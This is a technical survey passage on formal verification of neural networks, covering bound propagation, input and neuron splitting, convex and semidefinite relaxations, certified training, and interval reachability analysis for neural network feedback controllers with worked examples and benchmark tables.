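Many of the highly ranked tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) rely on bound propagation, according to Chiu and colleagues, who cite the competition's 2023 and 2024 reports. Some of the competition's problems remain open, and Marzari and colleagues selected instances on which leading formal verifiers reached no conclusion.

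### Choosing what to split

A bad split can achieve nothing. Marzari and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs $x_1\in[-2,2]$ and $x_2\in[-1,3]$, two hidden layers and the output

$$-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4h_1-2h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1+h_2),$$

where $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1+4x_2)$. IBP gives $[-56,32]$, while the true range is $[-33,18.86]$. (The paper gives 18.89 for the upper end, but the exact value is $132/7$.) Halving the range of $x_1$ and running IBP on both halves lowers the upper end from 32 to 26. Halving the range of $x_2$ instead leaves the overall interval at $[-56,32]$, because the half with $x_2\ge1$ still has the same hidden output ranges as the full box.

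BernBRS, the program by Albool and Shoukry, computes the set of inputs that lead to a given target output, for networks with polynomial activations. It estimates in advance which cut will reduce the gap most. When each neuron's upper and lower lines are parallel, the gap is the sum of the neurons' contributions $\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is neuron $j$'s relaxation width times the absolute value of its back-substituted coefficient. Halving neuron $j$'s interval removes about three quarters of $\theta_j$, so the neuron's score is $\tfrac34\theta_j$.

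Halving input $i$ affects every neuron. Let $S_{ji}$ be the share of neuron $j$'s interval width that comes from this input. The cut then shrinks the interval by a factor of about $1-S_{ji}/2$ and the relaxation width by the square of that, so the input's score is

$$\sum_j\theta_j\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-\tfrac12S_{ji}\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

BernBRS chooses the cut with the highest score. If 100 neurons contribute equally to the gap and all inputs have equal shares, each neuron scores 0.75 percent of the gap. With five inputs, each input scores 19 percent, so the program cuts the box. With the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, each input scores 0.13 percent, so it cuts a neuron's interval instead.

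For ReLU, the rates above suggest different scores. Splitting a neuron at its kink removes its whole contribution, so its score is $\theta_j$. Halving an input removes about $\tfrac12\sum_j\theta_jS_{ji}$ if the kinks stay centred. In the same example, a neuron scores 1 percent, while an input scores 10 percent with five inputs and 0.06 percent with 784, so the better choice is still to split an input in the first case and a neuron in the second. These scores are only estimates because they ignore how a split changes the coefficients and the intervals of later layers. A wrong estimate wastes time but does not affect soundness.

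Even the best single split may do little in a large network. A neuron's pre-activation interval must cover the case where all terms push the sum in the same direction, but for most network inputs the pre-activation lies close to its mean. Halving the interval therefore leaves almost all inputs in one piece. To address this, BernBRS also makes joint splits. It samples network inputs, finds the mean and standard deviation of each important neuron's pre-activation, and restricts the neuron to the interval within four standard deviations of the mean if this is less than half as wide as the original. It keeps the two tails of each neuron as separate pieces. Restricting $p$ neurons one after another gives at most $2p+1$ pieces, instead of the $3^p$ that independent three-way splits would produce.

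BernBRS uses the samples only to choose where to cut. The pieces still cover every input, so the bounds remain guaranteed. Marzari and colleagues instead replace the hidden neurons' guaranteed intervals with estimates from random inputs. Narrower intervals allow tighter lines, and their method certified a radius up to 3.62 times as large as that of worst-case verifiers. However, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99 percent. For example, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss the 0.1 percent of inputs with the lowest outputs is $0.999^n$, which falls below 1 percent at $n=4603$. With that many samples, the estimated minimum probably holds for 99.9 percent of the inputs, but an attacker would look for the exceptions. Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory to limit how far an exception can fall outside the estimate, but this guarantee is also probabilistic,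 so their output interval is not an inclusion function in the strict sense.

### The cost of small boxes

Halving every side of an input box with $n$ dimensions creates $2^n$ smaller boxes. To reduce a quadratic gap by a factor of 100, each side has to become ten times shorter, which takes $10^n$ boxes. This is 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but far too many for an image. At a ReLU kink the gap shrinks only linearly, so the sides have to become a hundred times shorter. Only the boxes that a kink crosses have to be this small. Kinks form surfaces of dimension $n-1$, so there are on the order of $100^{n-1}$ such boxes, or $10^8$ for five inputs.

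A program that splits only undecided boxes needs far fewer, but, as in global optimisation, they cluster near the lowest point, here the input where the margin is smallest. Suppose the margin is $m+c\,d^2$ at distance $d$ from that input, and the lower bound on a box of width $w$ is too low by $\tau w^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the convergence order. A box near the minimum stays undecided until

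$$w<(m/\tau)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $c=\tau=1$ and $m=0.01$, the program has to split boxes down to a width of 0.1 with second-order bounds and 0.01 with first-order bounds. When the boxes are twice that wide, the undecided region is a ball of radius 0.17 with second-order bounds and 0.1 with first-order bounds. In five dimensions, the ball has the volume of about three boxes in the second-order case and about 16,000 in the first-order case. A small minimum margin therefore takes a lot of computation, and a minimum margin of exactly zero can keep the program splitting forever unless its bounds become exact on small boxes.

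In a ReLU network, splitting neurons at their kinks avoids having to shrink the boxes slowly, but a network that uses many small linear pieces to approximate a smooth function has many neurons to split.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Without splitting, there is a limit to how tight the bounds can become if the relaxation treats each neuron separately. For ReLU, the best such relaxation is the triangle between the chord and the two lower lines 0 and $z$. Any valid pair of lines encloses this triangle, so a linear program that uses the triangles gives a bound at least as tight as any choice of slopes. Tighter hidden intervals also give smaller triangles, so the tightest result comes from solving such a program for both ends of every hidden neuron's interval, layer by layer, and then for the output. Salman and colleagues call the limit a convex relaxation barrier and prove that it also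 applies to methods that solve the dual problem (a companion optimisation problem whose solutions bound the original).

They computed this limit on a 1,000-node cluster, using more than 22 processor-years. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, and each was trained normally, on adversarial examples, or with certified training, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss. They compared the limit with the results of a fast method with fixed slopes and a gradient-based attack that searches for misclassified inputs. For small networks they also ran an exact solver with a one-hour time limit.

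The table gives results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. The robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies for some perturbation within the radius. The attack gives a lower bound on this error, and the relaxations give upper bounds. Where the exact solver ran out of time, the robust error is known only to within a range.

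| Training | Radius per pixel | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the adversarially trained network, the enormous computation lowers the upper bound by about 10 points but leaves at least 27 points of overestimation. The bound for the network with certified training already had little room for improvement.

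A second experiment measured the largest certifiable radius for ten images from each of two datasets. For handwritten digits, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times with certified training. For small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius. These ratios somewhat overstate how loose the relaxation is, because an attack can miss the nearest misclassified input, but the exact solver's results in the first experiment confirm that the relaxation causes much of the gap.

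The barrier applies to α-CROWN because its slopes only choose among lines that bound the triangle. It does not apply to branch-and-bound, which uses new triangles on every piece, or to relaxations that link several neurons.

### Relaxing several neurons jointly

Salman and colleagues name lost correlations between pre-activations as one possible source of the looseness. For example, let $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on $[-1,1]^2$, and let the output be $h_1+h_2$. Each pre-activation ranges over $[-2,2]$, so the chords give $h_1\le\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$ and $h_2\le\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1$. These bounds sum to $x_1+2$, which has a maximum of 3. The true maximum is 2, but even the triangle relaxation cannot give an upper bound below 3.

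The pre-activations cannot both be large. Together they fill a diamond inside the square $[-2,2]^2$, and when one of them equals 2, the other is 0. The sum $h_1+h_2$ is a convex function of the input, so any affine function that lies above it at the four corners of the box lies above it everywhere. Its values are 2 at the corners with $x_1=1$ and 0 at those with $x_1=-1$, which gives the joint constraint

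$$h_1+h_2\le 1+x_1.$$

This single inequality lowers the upper bound from 3 to the exact value, 2. Multi-neuron methods look for such constraints on groups of neurons. Useful ones are hard to find because there are so many possible groups. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions of β-CROWN, take constraints (cutting planes) from a mixed-integer solver and add them to bound propagation.

Semidefinite methods link neurons through products. The equation $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is equivalent to $h\ge0$, $h\ge z$ and $h(h-z)=0$. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and collects these in a matrix $M$. When the entries are true products, $M$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v\ge0$ for every vector $v$. The relaxation keeps this condition but no longer requires the entries to be products, which makes the problem convex. *Quadratic Characterizations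 for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* tightens such a relaxation for ReLU networks by coupling neurons in blocks and using narrower bounds before and after each activation. For the hyperbolic tangent, it fits quadratic inequalities to sampled points and then proves that they hold on the whole interval.

The improvement can be large. Chiu and colleagues tested 200 images on a small fully connected digit classifier, with perturbations in a Euclidean ball of radius 1. The recursive linear program with triangles certified 9 percent of the images, while a semidefinite relaxation certified 53 percent. No method could have certified more than 54 percent, because an attack succeeded on the rest. But the semidefinite method took about 18 minutes per image. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons, and it cannot handle networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

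### Inputs in a Euclidean ball

Bound propagation is especially loose for a Euclidean ball, the set of inputs within distance $\rho$ of a centre. Linear relaxations use a separate interval for each neuron, so they allow any combination in the box around the ball. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre. SDP-CROWN avoids this looseness with less computation than a full semidefinite program. It keeps the slopes from back-substitution but computes a better constant term directly for the ball.

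For one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, a short argument gives this constant. Consider $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, and a lower bound with slopes $g$. Let

$$q_i=\min\{c_i-g_i,\ g_i,\ 0\}.$$

Coordinate $i$ contributes $(c_i-g_i)x_i$ to the difference $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x$ if $x_i\ge0$, and $g_i|x_i|$ if $x_i<0$. Both are at least $q_i|x_i|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these terms is at least $-\rho\|q\|_2$, where $\|q\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $q$. Hence

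$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ \ge\ g^\top x-\rho\|q\|_2\quad\text{whenever } \|x\|_2\le\rho.$$

No larger constant is valid for the same slopes, because some $x$ with $|x_i|$ proportional to $|q_i|$ attains equality. On the surrounding box, where the only constraint is that every $|x_i|$ is at most $\rho$, the constant becomes $-\rho\|q\|_1$, which uses the sum of the absolute values of the $q_i$ instead of the length of $q$. This sum is at most $\sqrt n$ times the length, so the improvement reaches a factor of $\sqrt n$ if all the $q_i$ are equal, but there is no improvement if only one is nonzero.

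For $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the unit disc, ordinary bound propagation gives the lower bound $-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2-1$, whose minimum on the disc is $-1.707$. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant $-1$ with $-0.707$, which raises the bound's minimum to $-1.414$, the true minimum of the function.

If the ball has a centre $\hat x$ other than zero, the method uses one extra parameter $\lambda>0$. The term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2-\rho^2)$ is never positive on the ball, so adding it to the difference can only lower it. Minimising the result one coordinate at a time gives the constant

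$$-\tfrac12\Bigl(\lambda\bigl(\rho^2-\|\hat x\|_2^2\bigr)+\tfrac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\Bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector $q$ computed with the slopes $g+\lambda\hat x$ in place of $g$. Every $\lambda>0$ gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can tune $\lambda$ together with the slopes. In a deep network, SDP-CROWN adds one $\lambda$ per layer. The factor $\sqrt n$ is proved only for one layer and a ball centred at zero, and for deeper networks the evidence is experimental.

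The next table gives the percentage of 200 test images (MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs) that each method certified, and the average time per image. The Lipschitz method multiplies the layers' largest stretching factors to bound how fast the output can change. This takes at most about a second for the whole network.

| Network | Radius | Limit from attack | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN |
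|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 36 (302 s) | 29 | 32.5 (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 0 (66 s) | 0 (307 s) | 77 | 79.5 (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 (8.7 s) | 3 (193 s) | 33 | 49.5 (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 (5.8 s) | 35.5 (63 s) | 36.5 | 42.5 (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 (47 s) | 5 (289 s) | 47.5 | 63.5 (73 s) |

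The last network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN certifies 63.5 percent of the images on it, while the best other bound-propagation methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, certify 6 percent. Splitting is more effective on the small fully connected network. β-CROWN certifies more images there than SDP-CROWN, and GCP-CROWN certifies 41 percent, but both take minutes per image instead of seconds.

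Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep their Lipschitz bounds small. This explains why even the crude Lipschitz method does well, and the percentages may be lower for networks with ordinary training. The results also do not apply to box-shaped perturbations, for which the box is already the correct input set.

### Training networks with tight bounds

The certified network in the barrier study had much tighter bounds than the others because its training had minimised them. In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, the program computes lower bounds $\underline m$ on the margins between the correct class and the others, and minimises

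$$\kappa\,\mathcal L\bigl(f(x_0),y\bigr)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L\bigl(-\underline m(x_0,\varepsilon),y\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ the radius. The first term rewards accuracy on the unperturbed image, and the second rewards a large certified margin. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between them.

Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and the loss grows with the radius. In the study by Salman and colleagues, a digit classifier with two hidden layers had a test error of 2.05 percent after normal training. Certified training raised it to 4.09 percent at radius 0.1, 15.72 percent at 0.2 and 39.22 percent at 0.3. The trade-off looks worthwhile at radius 0.1. Adversarial training gave a slightly lower test error of 3.33 percent, but the fast relaxation could then certify correct labels for only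 29 percent of the images, compared with 82 percent after certified training. The network has only 200 hidden neurons and so little spare capacity, which means larger networks may lose less accuracy.

Tighter bounds do not always train better networks. Zhu and colleagues argue that they should help, because a loose bound penalises the network for errors of the relaxation and so restricts its weights more than necessary. Yet IBP, the loosest of the common methods, outperformed earlier linear relaxations in certified training against large box-shaped perturbations. This is possible because training changes the network as well as the bound, so a bound that is loose on most networks can still lead to weights for which it is tight.

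Networks trained with IBP have many permanently inactive ReLU neurons, which add no relaxation error but also contribute nothing to the classification. Lyu and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a ramp-shaped activation with adjustable parameters, which leaves the neurons in more varied states. Networks with this activation had the lowest certified error rates reported up to 2021 on two of the standard image datasets and a larger one with 200 classes.

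CROWN-IBP combines tight and loose bounds during training. IBP's bounds are so wide at the beginning that training can become unstable, so CROWN-IBP starts with tighter bounds from one backward pass, which uses IBP's intervals for the hidden layers, and gradually shifts the weight to pure IBP. Lyu and colleagues report that this gave lower certified errors than IBP alone.

Another approach is to penalise loose bounds during training. Zhu and colleagues take the input at which the relaxed lower bound is smallest, run the actual network on it, and subtract the bound from the network's margin. The true minimum lies between the bound and this margin, so their difference limits how loose the bound can be. For $N$ on the box of radius 0.25, parallel lines give the bound $-0.125$ at $(0.25,0)$, where the network's output is 0, so the bound is at most 0.125 too low. Adding this difference to the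 training loss improved certified accuracy. Penalising the differences between relaxed and actual pre-activations improved it more, since the two outputs can be close even when the hidden values are far apart. In all their experiments, networks trained with these penalties had higher certified accuracy than those trained with the same relaxation alone.

The best bound for training also depends on the shape of the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues point out that when perturbations lie in a Euclidean ball, IBP can do poorly at certifying convolutional networks, and linear relaxations can give better certificates.

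## Using the bounds in feedback control

A classifier evaluates its network once per image. A controller evaluates its network over and over, because each output changes the state of the system and the new state is the next input. Suppose that the state $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot x=f(x,u,w),\qquad u=N(x),$$

where the network's output $u$ is, for example, a steering angle, and $w$ is a disturbance from a known box. The function $f$ describes the plant, the system without its controller. The states that the system can be in at time $t$, given a box of possible starting states, form the reachable set. If a box around the reachable set avoids an obstacle at every moment, so does the system.

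An output range for $N$ rarely gives useful boxes. A controller stabilises a system by reacting to the state, for instance braking when a car is too fast and accelerating when it is too slow. The range of the control over a box of speeds contains both reactions, so a proof that uses only the range must allow for a controller that accelerates when the car is too fast. Affine bounds keep the dependence of the control on the state.

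### A linear example

Jafarpour and colleagues show the difference with a linear plant and a linear controller:

$$\dot x_1=-2x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1-2x_2+u,\qquad u=-3x_1-3x_2.$$

The plant is stable even with $u=0$, and the controller speeds up its return to the origin. The task is to find boxes $|x_1|\le\xi_1$, $|x_2|\le\xi_2$ that are forward invariant, meaning that trajectories that start inside stay inside. A box has this property if the velocity never points outward on any face. By symmetry, only the faces $x_1=\xi_1$ and $x_2=\xi_2$ need checking.

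On the face $x_1=\xi_1$ the outward velocity is at most $-2\xi_1+\xi_2$, so the ratio $\xi_1/\xi_2$ must be at least $\tfrac12$. The control does not appear here, so this condition is the same for every method. On the face $x_2=\xi_2$ there are three ways to treat the control:

- If the proof uses only the control's range on the whole box, $u$ may be as large as $3\xi_1+3\xi_2$. The outward velocity can then reach $4\xi_1+\xi_2$, which is positive for every box, so this method certifies none.
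- If the proof uses the control's range on the face, where $x_2=\xi_2$, then $u\le3\xi_1-3\xi_2$ and the outward velocity is at most $4\xi_1-5\xi_2$. This certifies ratios from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac54$.
- If the proof substitutes the formula for $u$, then $\dot x_2=-2x_1-5x_2\le2\xi_1-5\xi_2$. This certifies ratios from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac52$, which are all the invariant boxes centred at the origin.

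The second method is too cautious because $x_1$ occurs twice, with coefficient $1$ in the plant and $-3$ in the controller. Its worst case sets $x_1=\xi_1$ in the plant and $x_1=-\xi_1$ in the controller. This is the dependency problem again, and adding the coefficients before taking the worst case avoids it.

### The embedding system

The same check on faces also yields reachable sets. An embedding system tracks the lower corner $\underline x(t)$ and the upper corner $\overline x(t)$ of a moving box. For a plant with $n$ state variables it is an ordinary differential equation in $2n$ variables:

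$$\dot{\underline x}_i=\underline F_i(\text{lower face } i),\qquad \dot{\overline x}_i=\overline F_i(\text{upper face } i).$$

Here $F$ is an inclusion function for the closed loop, the plant together with its controller. The lower face $i$ is the part of the box where $x_i=\underline x_i$, and the upper face $i$ is the part where $x_i=\overline x_i$. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the box contains the reachable set at every time, so one trajectory of the embedding system bounds infinitely many trajectories of the original system. This holds because a trajectory could leave the box only through a face, and each face moves outward at least as fast as any state on it. A comparison lemma for differential equations handles the case of equal speeds.

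Evaluating $F$ on faces, rather than on the whole interval, is essential. For $\dot x=-x$ on $[-r,r]$, the velocity at the upper end is $-r$, so the interval shrinks like $re^{-t}$, exactly as the true reachable set does. Over the whole interval, the velocity ranges from $-r$ to $r$, and a program that used the upper bound $r$ to move the upper end would make the interval grow.

In the linear example, a symmetric box stays symmetric. Its half-widths satisfy $\dot\xi_1=-2\xi_1+\xi_2$ and one of the equations in the table. The last column gives the half-widths after one unit of time, starting from the square $[-1,1]^2$.

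| Use of the controller | Equation for $\xi_2$ | $(\xi_1,\xi_2)$ at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Range on the whole box | $\dot\xi_2=4\xi_1+\xi_2$ | $(2.99,\ 11.79)$ |
| Range on each face | $\dot\xi_2=4\xi_1-5\xi_2$ | $(0.368,\ 0.368)$ |
| Affine dependence | $\dot\xi_2=2\xi_1-5\xi_2$ | $(0.262,\ 0.149)$ |
| True reachable set | | $(0.113,\ 0.076)$ |

With the range on the whole box, the computed set grows without limit although the system is stable.

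### Two ways to insert the network bounds

For a neural network, the second and third methods become two general constructions. The interconnection-based approach evaluates the network's affine bounds on a face to get a range for $u$, then passes the face and this range to any inclusion function for the plant. The program can run CROWN once on the box and evaluate the resulting affine bounds on all $2n$ faces.

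The interaction-based approach combines the formulas before it computes a range. It expands the plant around a corner of the box, using the cornered Jacobian form. Let $\underline J_x$ and $\underline J_u$ be lower bounds on the plant's derivatives with respect to the state and the control, and let $\underline u$ be a lower bound on the control. Leaving out the disturbance, one gets

$$f(x,N(x))\ \ge\ f(\underline x,\underline u)+\underline J_x(x-\underline x)+\underline J_u\bigl(N(x)-\underline u\bigr).$$

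The network's affine bounds now replace $N(x)$. As in back-substitution, positive entries of $\underline J_u$ take the lower map and negative entries take the upper map. The total coefficient of $x$ is

$$\underline H=\underline J_x+\underline J_u^{+}\underline C+\underline J_u^{-}\overline C,$$

and only then does the method pick the worst corner. In the linear example, the coefficient of $x_1$ in $\dot x_2$ is $1-3=-2$. The interconnection-based approach treats the two terms separately, and their absolute values add up to 4.

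The interconnection-based approach is faster, and it accepts any inclusion function for the plant and any interval bounds for the network. The interaction-based approach needs a differentiable plant and affine network bounds. For linear plants, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the interaction-based boxes always lie inside the interconnection-based ones. For nonlinear plants, neither approach is always better, but a program can intersect the boxes from both.

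### Recomputing the bounds as the box moves

Affine maps computed on one box are valid only inside that box, and a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second crosses a box 0.1 metres wide in 0.05 seconds. The program therefore reruns CROWN on the current box at each integration step. If it computed the maps only once, on a region covering the whole route, many more neurons would be unstable and the gap between the bounds would be far larger.

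*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares three ways to bound the network's output when computing reachable boxes. The global version uses the network's range on the whole box. The hybrid version computes linear bounds on the whole box and evaluates them on each face. The local version computes new linear bounds on each face, which takes $2n$ runs of CROWN per step instead of one. According to the paper, for ReLU networks the local boxes lie inside the hybrid ones, which lie inside the global ones.

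This order can fail with CROWN's adaptive rule for the lower line, which is not monotone. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with $x_1\in[-1,1]$ and $x_2\in[-1,0.9]$, maps computed on the whole box give a lower bound of 0, but the local version, which recomputes the maps on the face $x_2=0.9$, gives a looser bound of $-0.1$ there.

The algorithm in the same paper saves time by partitioning at two levels. It cuts the current set into a few large pieces and runs CROWN on each, then cuts the large pieces into smaller ones and uses the stored maps to move those forward. After each control step, it draws one box around all the results and partitions that box again.

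### Errors that better network bounds cannot remove

In the table for the linear example, the affine method uses the minimal inclusion function of the closed loop, but its box is still about twice as wide as the true reachable set. The remaining error comes from the wrapping effect, because the method encloses a tilted set in an upright box at every moment.

A pure rotation, $\dot x_1=x_2$ and $\dot x_2=-x_1$, makes this easy to calculate. On the face $x_1=\xi_1$ the outward velocity can reach $\xi_2$, and on the face $x_2=\xi_2$ it can reach $\xi_1$. The embedding system with the minimal inclusion function is therefore $\dot\xi_1=\xi_2$, $\dot\xi_2=\xi_1$, and a square with half-width $r$ grows to $re^{t}$. After one revolution, at $t=2\pi$, the true set is back in its original position, but the computed square is 535 times as wide. (Moore's square, which is wrapped only every 45 degrees,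 grows 16-fold.)

The error is proportional to the size of the initial box, so it converges with order 1 even though the inclusion function has no excess width. Jafarpour and colleagues note that this can happen in general. If the initial square is cut into $100\times100$ pieces, the computed box for each piece is still more than five times as wide as the original square after one revolution.

For a smooth controller, the gap between the network's bounds shrinks with the square of the box width. The wrapping error shrinks only linearly, so it dominates on narrow boxes, and tightening the network's bounds helps little there. With ReLU, a kink inside the box adds an error that is also linear in the width.

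Numerical integration is another source of error. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, but the continuous-time experiments below use Euler's method. For $\dot x=-x$ and a step of 0.125, eight Euler steps shrink the interval's half-width from $r$ to $0.344r$, while the true reachable set at that time has half-width $0.368r$. The computed interval therefore leaves out reachable states, so a rigorous proof also needs a bound on the integration error.

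### Experiments with ReachMM

ReachMM is the Python toolbox in which Jafarpour and colleagues implement both approaches, with CROWN bounds from auto_LiRPA. One of their comparisons uses the double integrator, a standard model of a mass pushed by a force, in discrete time. With position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, each step computes

$$x_1\leftarrow x_1+x_2+\tfrac12u,\qquad x_2\leftarrow x_2+u.$$

The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and the initial box is $[2.5,3]\times[-0.25,0.25]$. The system runs for five discrete time steps, so there is no integration error. The competing methods are ReachLP, which uses linear relaxations, and ReachLipBnB, which combines branch-and-bound with Lipschitz constants. Each program ran with a fast and a precise setting.

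| Program | Fast setting: time, area | Precise setting: time, area |
|---|---|---|
| ReachMM | 0.103 s, 0.062 | 1.76 s, 0.0099 |
| ReachLP, uniform partition | 0.212 s, 0.15 | 3.15 s, 0.010 |
| ReachLP, simulation-guided partition | 0.913 s, 0.53 | 2.16 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 s, 0.54 | 3.68 s, 0.012 |

For linear plants, the interaction-based bounds are the same as ReachLP's, as Jafarpour and colleagues note, so ReachMM's advantage over ReachLP probably comes from its adaptive partitioning and implementation. At the precise settings, the areas are almost the same as with the uniform partition, and ReachMM takes a little over half the time.

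Another experiment uses a nonlinear bicycle model whose four state variables are two coordinates, heading and speed. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons imitates a controller that drives the vehicle to the origin around a circular obstacle. Over a horizon of 1.5 seconds, the method that uses only the control's range was the fastest but had low accuracy. The interconnection-based approach was more accurate and took only slightly longer.

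The interaction-based approach was notably slower, and although it was more accurate over short times, it lost this advantage later. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute the loss to the Jacobian bounds, because a wider box gives wider intervals for the plant's derivatives, and these make the box grow even faster. Intersecting the bounds from both approaches gave better results than either approach alone. The mixed Jacobian form, which lets the coordinates vary one after another, improved the interaction-based boxes considerably with almost no extra computation.

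The largest experiment is a platoon of up to 50 vehicles, each with four state variables, for a maximum of 200. A network controls the leader, and every other vehicle uses a simple formula to follow the one in front. The table gives runtimes in seconds, including those of POLAR and JuliaReach, two tools based on Taylor models.

| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
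|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.297 | 0.635 | 9.35 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.399 | 1.37 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.574 | 3.14 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.999 | 9.74 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.42 | 46.4 | 4,256 | failed |

For nine vehicles, the interaction-based boxes were visibly tighter than the interconnection-based ones. The network is the same size in every row, so the experiment shows how the methods scale with the size of the plant but not with the size of the network.

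### Boxes against Taylor models and polynomials

A Taylor model writes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus a small interval for the remaining error. Unlike a box, it stores how the coordinates depend on each other. In the rotation example, the polynomial $x_1(t)=x_1(0)\cos t+x_2(0)\sin t$ is exact, so the set has not grown after a full revolution. Programs can also bound the integration error and add it to this interval. However, a full quadratic polynomial in 200 variables has 20,301 coefficients, and a Taylor model needs one such polynomial for each state variable.

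ReachMM was faster than POLAR on two of three problems from the 2022 ARCH-COMP verification competition and slower on the third. It verified an adaptive cruise control system in 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.39 for POLAR and 0.26 for JuliaReach. On a spacecraft docking problem, ReachMM took 0.24 seconds and POLAR took 43.7. On TORA, an oscillating cart with a rotating weight, POLAR took 0.14 seconds, JuliaReach 0.69 and ReachMM 5.59. ReachMM also needed extra variables for TORA, the sum and the difference of two coordinates, whose intervals cut off corners of the box. It could not verify the competition's other problems because their time horizons were long and the errors built up too much.

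All these measurements come from the developers of the interval method, and the platoon table compares runtimes but not the tightness of the sets. But the POLAR and JuliaReach versions of the platoon omitted the disturbances and the acceleration limit, which should have made the problem easier for those tools. The evidence supports using boxes for large systems over short horizons and for repeated checks while a system is running. For a small system over a long horizon, Taylor models are the better first choice.

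### Safety for all time

A reachable set covers a limited period, while a forward invariant set guarantees safety forever. Harapanahalli and colleagues certify invariance in their paper on that subject by evaluating the embedding system once. If every lower face has a velocity bound of at least zero and every upper face has one of at most zero,

$$\dot{\underline x}\ge0,\qquad \dot{\overline x}\le0,$$

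then no velocity on the boundary points outward, and by Nagumo's theorem the box is forward invariant. With the minimal inclusion function the condition is also necessary. The test involves no integration, so Euler errors cannot affect it.

If the inclusion function is monotone and one box is certified as invariant, every later box on the embedding system's trajectory is also invariant and lies inside the earlier ones. The boxes converge to a smallest box, which attracts every trajectory that starts in the first box. Stored affine maps give this monotonicity, but recomputed CROWN bounds may not. A program that recomputes the maps can still test each new box separately, because the test does not require monotonicity.

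The difference between ReLU and smooth activations matters near an equilibrium. Suppose that a linear plant and its controller push the state back from the faces of a box of radius $r$ with speed at least $sr$, and that disturbances push outward with speed at most $\omega$. If the looseness of a smooth controller's bounds adds at most $cr^2$, the test succeeds when

$$sr-cr^2\ge\omega,$$

which some radius satisfies if $s^2\ge4c\omega$. With $s=1$, $c=2$ and $\omega=0.1$, boxes with radii from 0.138 to 0.362 pass. If a ReLU kink runs through the equilibrium, the looseness is proportional to the radius, say $gr$, and the condition becomes $(s-g)r\ge\omega$. When $g\ge s$, no radius satisfies it, and shrinking the box does not help.

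For many mechanical systems, no controller can make a box invariant. If $x_1$ is a position and $x_2$ a velocity, then $\dot x_1=x_2$, so at a corner where both are positive, the position increases whatever the force, and the state leaves the box. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore change coordinates to $y=Tx$ and look for boxes in $y$, which are parallelotopes (slanted boxes) in $x$. With the force $u=-2x_1-3x_2$, the system has eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$, and every box around the origin in eigenvector coordinates is invariant. For a neural controller, they add $T^{-1}$ to the network as an extra first layer, so that CROWN bounds the network directly on the slanted set.

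The test system has a leader and a follower, with eight state variables in total. The leader's network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the disturbances are at most 0.005 in each direction. The program verified the first parallelotope in 0.38 seconds and computed a family of 93 nested ones in 40 seconds.

### Controllers that solve an optimisation problem

Some controllers have no explicit formula. For example, a safety filter based on control barrier functions solves an optimisation problem at every moment to find the smallest change to a planned control that keeps the state in a safe set. The filter can still make the state grow without bound or settle at a new, unwanted equilibrium. Reachable sets can reveal this in advance, but computing them directly would require solving the optimisation problem for a range of states.

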